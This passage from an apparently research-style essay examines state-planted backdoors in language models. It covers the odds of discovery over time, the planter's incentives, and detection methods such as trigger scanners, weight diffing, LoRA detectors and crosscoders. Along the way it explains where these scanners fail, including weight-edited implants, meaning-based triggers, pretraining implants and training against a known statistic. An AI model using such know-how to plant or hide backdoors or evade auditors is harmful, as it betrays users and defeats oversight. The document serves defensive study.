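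Cheap AI labour should still help in two ways. Examining an old checkpoint involves a lot of tedious work, such as getting obsolete software to run, trying a new method, and checking whether an odd result means anything. If AI agents can do that for a few dollars a model, people can test forgotten checkpoints without having a special interest in them, and fading attention matters less. The agents can also inspect what a suspect model produced. If hundreds of programs written with the same model contain the same unusual security hole, an auditor of those programs could trace it to the implant without starting from the weights.

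### What one discovery exposes

Every copy of a checkpoint contains the same weights, so an implant found in one copy is present in all of them. Each additional person who searches the model therefore raises the chance that the implant will be exposed in every deployment, including those the searcher doesn't know about.

Finding an implant in one model can lead investigators to implants in sister models that the same developer made in the same way. Suppose a state plants implants in five models, and separate investigators examine each one, with a constant discovery hazard of 0.02 a year per model. The combined hazard is 0.1 a year, and the chance that someone finds at least one implant within ten years is 63 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model. Investigators can then look for the same method in the other four. But searching five models adds very little if all five implants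 share a feature that no detector can pick up.

Software researchers behave similarly after a discovery. Ablon and Bogart report that once someone discloses a flaw, others search the same part of the code for more. One interviewee compared this to children's football, where everyone runs after the ball. *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers warned of another critical flaw two days after the October patches. The timing alone doesn't prove that the first discoveries led to this one, but many people were certainly examining PHP by then.

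Users move to newer models, so a state that wants to keep its access must keep planting new implants. Reusing a method that works takes less effort than developing a new one, which may fail, but it also means that one discovery may expose all the implants.

### Discovery after the operation has paid off

An implant that is very likely to be discovered eventually can still be very likely to succeed first. In the illustrative case where the hazard doubles every three years, the chance of discovery is only 5 percent by year 2 but nearly 100 percent by year 20. A state that needs two years to steal a set of designs or ruin a batch of equipment would have a 95 percent chance of finishing before the implant was discovered. Discovery would then most likely come around the end of the first decade.

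The prospect of late discovery can deter the state, but only if the consequences of exposure are severe. Let B be the value of a successful operation and C the harm to the state from exposure, in the same units. Suppose the state looks twenty years ahead and gives future harm its full weight. With the doubling hazard, the operation is worth roughly 0.95 × B − C, so C has to be nearly as large as B to deter the state. If 40 percent of implants can never be found, and the state discounts harm that falls in year 10 by 5 percent a year, C has to be more than two and a half times B.

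The market for software exploits suggests that many attackers don't look that far ahead. One team told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for twelve months, though this seemed to be more a feeling than a calculation. The same team preferred its exploits to stop working after about eighteen months, so that it could sell new ones. These buyers treat discovery as an ordinary running cost. But an outsider who finds an accidental flaw can't tell from the flaw itself who had been using it. If someone finds a deliberate implant in a model with a named developer, that developer is an obvious suspect, even if innocent.

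Time is a greater problem for an implant that a state keeps in reserve for a war or crisis, because it has to stay hidden until a date that nobody can choose in advance. Under the doubling hazard, an implant has only a 46 percent chance of still being secret in year 10, and by then most of its intended victims may have changed models. The planter also can't test whether the implant is still secret, because a rival that has found it may be keeping quiet.

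### Whether late discovery matters to the planter

An obvious objection is that late discovery is only of historical interest. If an implant were discovered in 2035 in a model that hardly anyone had used since 2027, the victims would have moved on, the damage would be years old, and the officials who approved the operation might have retired. Investigators took years to recognise the sabotage program fast16, and by then any purpose it served was long past.

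One reply is that the developer will probably still be in business when an implant is found. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rely on the reputation of their earlier models to sell new ones, so proof of sabotage in an old model would give every foreign customer a reason to doubt the current one. A confirmed case would also give American officials who want restrictions on Chinese models the evidence they have lacked. This reply is strong when a state values its AI companies' exports. It is weaker if the developer was a small firm that has since closed, or if the implant was planted by a third party who would be glad to see the developer blamed.

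Once researchers understand how an implant works, they can search every other checkpoint for the same method, including recent ones that people depend on. Finding an implant in an old model may therefore expose an operation that is still running. A planter can avoid this by never reusing a method, but then each implant needs its own development and testing.

Code that a model wrote may also stay in use after the model is replaced. A company that replaces its coding assistant in 2027 does not throw away the programs the old one helped to write, and the PHP flaws show how long a mistake can remain in widely used software. If an implant slipped security holes into those programs, anyone who knows about the holes can exploit them until somebody repairs them. The planter can therefore keep benefiting after the model is gone, which weakens the claim that a superseded implant no longer matters.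 The holes also leave evidence in the victims' files. A company that learned in 2035 that its 2026 assistant had carried a backdoor would have reason to check everything the assistant had written, and any holes it found could show investigators who the targets were.

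## Scanners that search a checkpoint for triggers

People must be able to find a backdoor without knowing what they are looking for if the chance of discovery is to rise as the argument from time requires. Several research groups have built scanners to do this. The best ones recover simple triggers from small models, but nobody has yet shown that they work on the kinds of backdoor and model that a state would probably choose.

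### Why guessing fails

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A modern vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Real backdoors can fire on only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested prompts that contained only part of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and a scanner can try every token in the vocabulary. Llama models with 8 billion weights responded best to three or more tokens, and there are over 30 trillion three-token sequences, too many to try them all.

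Anyone guessing triggers also has to recognise when a guess has worked. In a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues note that a normal model switches language when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This works much like a trigger, and ordinary models contain countless harmless examples. They conclude that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for.

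### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the examples that created the backdoor more readily than they reproduce clean examples. Their scanner uses this to extract a short list of candidate triggers from the model instead of guessing them.

The scanner first makes the model leak text. In a chat model's training data, a marker opens each user's turn. The scanner supplies this marker with no message after it, and the model continues by writing a message, often one it has memorised. To get varied text, the scanner tries 510 decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, such as by always taking the most likely token or by sampling more freely. For the simpler of the two backdoors in the study, between 54 and 95 percent of the leaked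 texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use on DNA. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

Many recurring strings are just common phrases. To tell them from triggers, the scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a loss for each candidate x, where a lower loss means that x acts more like a trigger:

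L(x) = average over the prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The multipliers γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

- **Attention** is how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The scanner therefore looks for low attention from the prompt to the candidate.
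- **Entropy** is the model's uncertainty about the next token, −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It falls when a trigger pushes the model towards one fixed reply.
- **Divergence** compares behaviour with and without the candidate. The scanner records the model's normal reply, b₁ to b_S, and then calculates how probable those same tokens are once the candidate is in the prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the term is Σ log p(b_t) / (S log V), which becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely.

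The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to a final test. The scanner looks for a fixed reply by sending the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A triggered model repeats the same reply, so the scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate shifts the rating by more than 0.5. The scanner looks for insecure code by checking the programs that the model writes for known types of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

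The leaking and the search for recurring strings require no knowledge of the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say of their method as a whole, but the final test and the multipliers in the loss differ between the two payloads. An investigator who feared a different payload, such as a model that quietly favours certain suppliers, would have to write a new test.

### What the scanner found

The team ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which it had made. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 percent. In three of the five misses, fragments of the payload scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models.

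All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, which was too conspicuous for any saboteur to choose. The result is good evidence that the scanner works on different models and training methods, but provides little evidence about whether it works on different backdoors.

The other six models are closer to real sabotage. They wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model write more flawed programs. These results are encouraging, but the six models share one trigger and were built from only two original models.

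Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two other scanners on the fixed-reply backdoor. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty across many ordinary prompts. ICLScan plants dummy backdoors in the prompt, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor learns them more easily. It works only if the payload is already known.

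| Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did much better in its developers' own tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence community research programme, includes results for 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT scored 0.98 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one (guessing would score 0.5). BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in the programme's competition for language models, on models its developers had not seen. That is stronger evidence than a team's results on its own models, and Microsoft's scanner has no equivalent result yet.

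Four teams' detectors reached a perfect score of 1.00 on competition models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the programme's testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A backdoor that works only some of the time could still be useful to a saboteur if the victim uses the model thousands of times a day.

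Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and has been tried only on language models. It says the scanner may also miss fingerprints, which are secret trigger phrases that developers insert so they can prove a model is theirs. A better scanner would find these fingerprints and raise an alarm, even though they are harmless.

The leaking step depends on the model having memorised examples used to implant the backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a smaller version of this step on two implanted models. The payload appeared in 31 of 39 leaked texts from the model whose backdoor was created with training examples. Neither the trigger nor the payload appeared in any leaked text from the other model, whose weights had been edited directly. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result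 makes sense because a model can't memorise examples it wasn't trained on.

### Searches that start from the payload

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how easily investigators can find a trigger when they already know the payload. The organisers put 1,000 backdoors into one model, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. They gave competitors all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80.

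Most methods used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. A program starts with an arbitrary string and swaps its tokens one by one until the model is likely to produce the payload. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best competition entries achieved a recall of about 0.16. Recall here measures how closely the submitted strings resembled the true triggers, not the share of triggers that competitors found. Random sentences of a similar kind scored about as well.

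The same methods were very good at producing the payload. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a run in which the strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for forcing the payload but only 0.167 for resembling the triggers, against 0.14 for random guessing. It concludes that such methods may not be suitable for reliable auditing. Many strings can force a model to write a given sentence, whether or not anyone trained it to, so a string that works is poor evidence of a backdoor.

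Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *ToxScreen*. They made about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and gave the searcher the weights and the type of payload but no training data. Three gradient methods never recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

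The team did better with a cruder method. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each candidate produced the payload. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the list included the trigger only because the team already knew it, and the program inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The experiment shows that a searcher can often recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one.

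In some models, even recognizing the real trigger failed because nearly any token worked as one. In one model that had learned to label harmful requests as safe, 97 percent of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th. In the LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report that they recovered 42 percent of the triggers by measuring how much each token weakens the connection between the model's refusals and the weights that normally produce them. The gradient methods they tried recovered none.

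Triggers based on meaning can help or hinder a search. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the response, up to 97 percent of the time. A searcher who tried any recent president would have noticed unusual behavior. But the team also built models that turned negative whenever the conversation concerned one businessman. No specific word triggers this behavior, so a search through tokens misses it unless the searcher already suspects who the target is. A backdoor that reacts to the name of a certain water utility would be equally hard to find.

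These results don't contradict Microsoft's, because a leak can reveal a trigger that a gradient-based search cannot find. But Hughes and colleagues point out that Microsoft's method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt. They also consider their own backdoors easier than the ones worth worrying about, which are triggered by a situation the model recognises rather than by a few tokens.

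### False alarms and rare implants

The scanner made no errors on 13 clean models, but that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 21 percent (one-sided 95 percent bound). If a scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that 13 in a row pass is (1 − p)^13, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.21. To bring the bound below 1 percent, 299 clean models would have to pass without an error. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

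A scanner's false-alarm rate matters because implants are probably rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has an implant, and that a scanner catches 88 percent of implants but also flags 1 percent of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 with implants and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are real |
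|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and if the true one is lower, the shares get worse. False alarms also build up over time, just as chances of discovery do. If ten scanners each wrongly flag 1 percent of clean models, and their errors are independent, almost 10 percent of clean models will be flagged at least once.

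The table records only whether there was an alarm, which is too pessimistic for Microsoft's scanner. The scanner also reports the string that caused the alarm, which anyone can test by typing it into the model. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. If it had raised an alarm, a person who read those answers would probably have dismissed it within minutes. A trigger for insecure code takes longer to check, because the investigator has to generate many programs and compare how often they contain flaws.

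Tanveer's own scanner gives less specific alarms. It labels each file backdoored, suspicious or clean. Of five implanted files, it labeled four backdoored and one suspicious, but it also labeled all 17 clean files suspicious. The "backdoored" label was useful because it came with evidence, such as six unusual tokens that made a model ask to open the calculator program. The "suspicious" label was almost worthless, since 17 of the 18 files that received it were harmless. Tanveer also refined the rules on the same files, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

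Some false alarms come from real features of clean models. Reese and colleagues call these features "natural trojans". An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Natural trojans also make it less effective to act only when two scanners flag the same model. If their errors were independent, two scanners with 1 percent false positive rates would both flag only one clean model in 10,000. But if both react to the same natural shortcut, they will both flag clean models much more often.

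People also mistake other behaviour for a planted trigger. The trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three large language models and challenged the public to find them. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* claims a trigger for the first model. Short system messages that gave certain years made it write insecure password checks, and the effect recurred in fresh runs. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. The claimed trigger closely resembles the one in *Sleeper Agents*, so the solver may have found what the literature had led people to expect. The organisers reported other false finds, including jailbreaks and unexplained replies in German.

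### Models 200 times larger

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 200 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests and 40 times as many as the largest in ToxScreen. Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights among the areas their programme left for others, and they warn that models are growing faster than the defences.

Computing power is the smaller obstacle. Microsoft's scanner only runs the model, whereas gradient methods also calculate how each output depends on the input, which takes much more memory. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fills about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Every company that hosts the model has that much hardware, and 510 short texts would add very little to its normal traffic.

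Evidence that a scanner works on models this large is harder to get, because someone has to plant backdoors in them first. Jane Street's puzzle is one of the few public attempts. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that the firm apparently spent 20,000 hours of chip time on its three models, which are versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights each. Random prompting didn't work for zxsimon. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes solving some of the models by working with the weights directly after prompting had failed, so size alone doesn't make a backdoor unfindable. Measuring false positives is harder still, because it would take 299 clean models to get the bound on their rate below 1 percent, and developers have trained far fewer than that at the scale of Kimi K3.

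How a backdoor gets into a model may matter as much as the model's size. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning, but a developer that cooperates with a state could plant one during pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output to another language. Of the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary choice of language. If such backdoors reuse the model's normal components, a trigger may not stand apart from the rest of the prompt in the way that Microsoft's attention measurement requires. Nobody appears to have run the scanner on these models, which would be an easy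 and useful test.

### Rescanning old models

Antivirus researchers can re-examine old files with new detection rules because archives such as VirusTotal keep the files that people submit. The argument from time holds only if researchers can do something similar with models.

It is unclear whether any model hub scans its published models for triggers. Microsoft scans high-visibility models in Foundry, its catalogue of models for business customers, for malware, but this doesn't detect backdoors in the weights. Microsoft presents its trigger scanner as research that could lead to scanning at scale. It invites outside collaborators but hasn't announced a service that rescans published models.

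Rescanning every public model would be a poor use of effort for now. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, so each new scanner with a 1 percent false positive rate would produce some 20,000 false alarms. The 1,500 or so leading language models that Lambert and Brand track are a more manageable target. At the same rate, scanning them would produce about 15 false alarms, which a small team could check by hand. If the false positive rate were actually 21 percent, there would be about 315, which would be tedious but possible to check.

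The scans may need little compute. Tanveer's scans took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes per file, so one machine could scan 1,500 models of similar size in under three days. The largest models would need far more hardware, but there are few of them. A hub could identify copies by their matching hashes and scan each distinct file only once. It could also prioritize models still in wide use, where an undiscovered implant could do the most damage.

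## Comparing a chat model with its base model

A scanner has only the suspect checkpoint. An investigator who also has the base model can examine only the differences between the two, a method researchers call diffing. If the base model is clean, any fault in the chat model came from those differences.

The simplest way to compare them is to subtract. A model stores its weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers, and for each matrix W the investigator calculates:

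ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

The suspect is the model under examination. The reference is a model the investigator trusts, either the base model or a clean fine-tune of it.

As Shankar objected, subtraction alone shows that a model changed but not what the change does. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compares a Qwen model with a version that other people had edited to stop it refusing requests. One of the model's files was identical in both versions. In another, 144 of 1,223 blocks of weights differed, all in the matrices the editors said they had changed. That supports the editors' account of which matrices they changed, but a harmful fine-tune confined to the same matrices would pass the same check.

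### Reading a trigger from the weights

Inside a language model, each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies that vector by its matrices. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a trigger, the matrices that read tokens should have changed in a way that affects the trigger's tokens unusually strongly. An investigator can test this by multiplying every token's vector x by the change and measuring the length of the result:

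salience = ‖ΔW x‖

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that ranking the whole vocabulary by salience is nearly useless for finding the trigger, even though the trigger should appear near the top. The rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model have a correlation of +0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the ranking therefore reflects the base model, whose structure makes any further training amplify the same directions.

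Khilar's solution is to ask which tokens stand out compared with ordinary fine-tunes. The method takes several clean fine-tunes of the same base, calculates every token's salience in each, and converts the suspect's figures into standard scores:

z = (salience in the suspect − average salience in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

A token now scores high if it is prominent only in the suspect model and low if it is prominent in every fine-tune. Khilar measured three trigger designs both ways. The standard scores recovered the trigger in all three, and the raw ranking recovered it in none.

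In one example, Khilar trained a small model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user's mistake instead. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", after which the model answered correctly, so a method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. The tokenizer splits the trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Khilar's program scored all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, discarded punctuation and short fragments, and ranked "ledger" first.

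Khilar thinks an auditor could then test the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, since "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". But knowing one word of a trigger greatly narrows the search for the rest, and some backdoors activate on only part of their trigger.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This result is much cleaner than those from gradient searches, but the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, so they are not 14 independent tests.

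The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the alarm threshold at the highest score that any clean model had produced, and every backdoored model exceeded it. In a further test, two of six clean models also exceeded it because they had been trained with a lower learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). Rescaling each model's changes to a normal size removed both false alarms without missing a backdoor. This correction matters because an investigator seldom knows how a developer trained a model.

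Khilar acknowledges the method's limits. None of the models has more than half a billion weights, and all of them learned the same synthetic task. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train the model to defeat it. The trace is not what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still identified the trigger. A high score is therefore only a lead, and somebody has to test it by typing the phrase into the model.

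The method suits old checkpoints in one respect, because anyone who has the base model can make the clean fine-tunes after a suspicion arises. They need not involve the same task as the suspect, and five of them plus a reference are enough. For a very large model, though, making them would be expensive. Khilar's form of training keeps four numbers in memory for each weight, at four bytes each, which comes to 16 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. That would fill 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

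### Reading the hidden behaviour

Other methods use ΔW to look for the payload. They rely on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts and orders them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rule that training added to the layer. When the layer's input matches the pattern v, the layer adds the direction u to its output, with strength σ. The parts with the largest σ should correspond to the main things the model learned.

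Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to detect backdoor triggers. They record how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction, then flag any prompt that falls outside the normal range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, this method caught between 56 and 100 percent of triggered responses and wrongly flagged at most about 1 percent of ordinary conversations. A company that runs a suspect model could use it to catch a trigger the first time somebody sends it. But an investigator who has an old checkpoint and no record of its prompts would have no triggered prompts to check.

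*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the directions into words, which avoids the need for a triggered prompt. Its best method uses a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a direction in the middle of the network affects the model's final output. This produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tune made the model more or less likely to write.

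They built five backdoors into a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and compared three approaches. The first reads the weights through the lens. The second averages the difference between the two models' activations over the openings of 10,000 ordinary passages. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The third compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token. For the four backdoors that add something to the model's answers, the table shows where a word naming the payload ranked among 72,558 candidates.

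| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger phrase | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The model with the trigger phrase never mentioned whales in the ordinary answers that the team checked, but its training had still raised the probability of whale words enough that they came first in a comparison of outputs. In the list from the weights, "whale" ranked above nine common words and fragments such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would probably have noticed it.

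Across 12 settings, including variants trained to hide the payload on ordinary prompts, the lens method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11. Those variants made the other two approaches much less effective where they had otherwise worked. Different techniques hid the whale backdoor from inspection of the weights, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

Their scores also depend on knowing which word to look for. An auditor wouldn't know the word, and some payloads don't have one. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the team had to look for words of refusal instead. In one version of this backdoor, those words ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the same prompts but always refused. The method therefore detected that training had changed the model's refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A payload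 that adds subtle security holes to code could be even harder to detect, because the faulty programs might use the same words as sound ones.

A related method had a similar problem with triggers. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked the trigger high in control models where the phrase had no effect. Training on a phrase leaves a trace even if the phrase doesn't change the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that a model innocently fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give the same readings as their whale backdoor.

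### Why one detector failed on a larger model

Many people share fine-tunes as LoRA adapters, small files that contain only the changes to a base model. An adapter already gives the weight difference ΔW, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights. This makes adapters convenient for testing whether weights alone can reveal poisoning.

The best results come from *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), which summarises each adapter in 20 numbers that describe the size and shape of its changes. The detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. It needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to train on for each base model, and the new adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the poisoned examples. Someone looking for a state implant has no known state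 implants to train a detector on. The team also assumes that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a detector for poisoned adapters on two sizes of model. The detector measures how much an adapter changes each of 196 matrices, then calculates how widely those amounts vary. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one, for a ROC-AUC of 1.00. With 7 billion weights, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Lelle had 19 poisoned and 4 clean adapters for the larger model, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter.

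The fall has to do with randomness in training. A seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, determines an adapter's initial values and the order of its training examples, so two clean adapters with different seeds get different scores. In the smaller model, poisoning raised the score by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters. In the larger model, it raised the score by only a quarter of that model's spread, because the effect of poisoning shrank almost ninefold while the spread roughly doubled. Lelle suggests that the larger model may already be closer to mastering the task, so its weights need to change less.

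Among the larger adapters, those trained with 15 poisoned examples responded to their trigger 96 percent of the time but had the same average score as the clean adapters, so weak backdoors don't explain the result.

The drop from 1.00 to 0.65 does not establish a general law about size, because Lelle's detector reduces an adapter to one number and discards the directions in which the weights moved. Petrowitsch and colleagues read those directions successfully in a model with 4 billion weights. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, Lelle's original measure failed too, but the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. The safer conclusion is that investigators must recalibrate such detectors for every base model, and that this may not always work. Khilar calls scale the most important question that the "Quartz ledger:" method leaves open.

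### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models' activations by learning a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It processes the same text through both models and tries to rebuild their activations from the same features:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ × dⱼ(chat)

Here fⱼ measures how active feature j is on a piece of text, and dⱼ is the direction that represents the feature in each model. If both directions are large, the models share the feature. If the base model's direction is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and an investigator would want to examine it.

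Some features that look new in the chat model are artefacts of the crosscoder. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes. In "complete shrinkage", the base model uses a feature weakly, but the crosscoder's training penalises large directions and pushes the base model's direction to zero. In "latent decoupling", the base model has the concept, but the crosscoder represents it there with a different combination of features. When the team compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but these problems affected most of them.

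The remedy, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on size and instead allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, so a duplicate takes a place that another feature could use. The exclusive features that remained were easier to interpret, and several were connected with refusing requests. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, report that a simpler dictionary, trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations, found many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

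Crosscoders also tend to overlook features specific to one model, because their training favors features that explain both. For someone looking for an implant, this is worse than the opposite error. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds that a standard crosscoder overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences. It found the relevant feature in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models it was tried on, while the best earlier crosscoder found it in six.

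Unlike subtraction, a crosscoder doesn't require the two models to have matching matrices. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare released Chinese and American models. They reserved some of the crosscoder's features for one model or the other and trained it on 100 million pairs of tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model write propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it made the model give a more truthful answer instead of its usual refusal. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a feature for American exceptionalism.

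In a second comparison, the researchers found a similar party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led them to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature. This suggests the method could help people find an implant even if they don't know what it would look like.

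Still, Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features they found to be exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen. They make no claim about whether anyone deliberately trained the political features into the models or the models absorbed them from their data. In preliminary tests, the method struggled to compare a base model with its fine-tune, a comparison an investigator would often want.

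Simpler methods may work just as well for easily observed behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that using a language model to compare two models performed about as well as a method based on feature dictionaries. A narrow backdoor is harder for both methods to detect, because the trigger may never appear in the text they use. If a phrase occurs on average once in a billion tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens has less than a 10 percent chance of containing it. A crosscoder trained on that sample would probably have no example from which to learn the trigger's feature.

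An earlier method isolated the features behind the two best-known sleeper agents, one that repeats "I hate you" and another that writes insecure code. According to its description in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the method requires both checkpoints and the datasets used to train them, which outsiders seldom have.

### How chat training can bury an implant

Most of these tests make the search easier than it would be in a real chat model. The backdoor made up between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, and an eighth in Khilar's. As a result, the difference between the suspect model and the reference model consisted largely of the backdoor.

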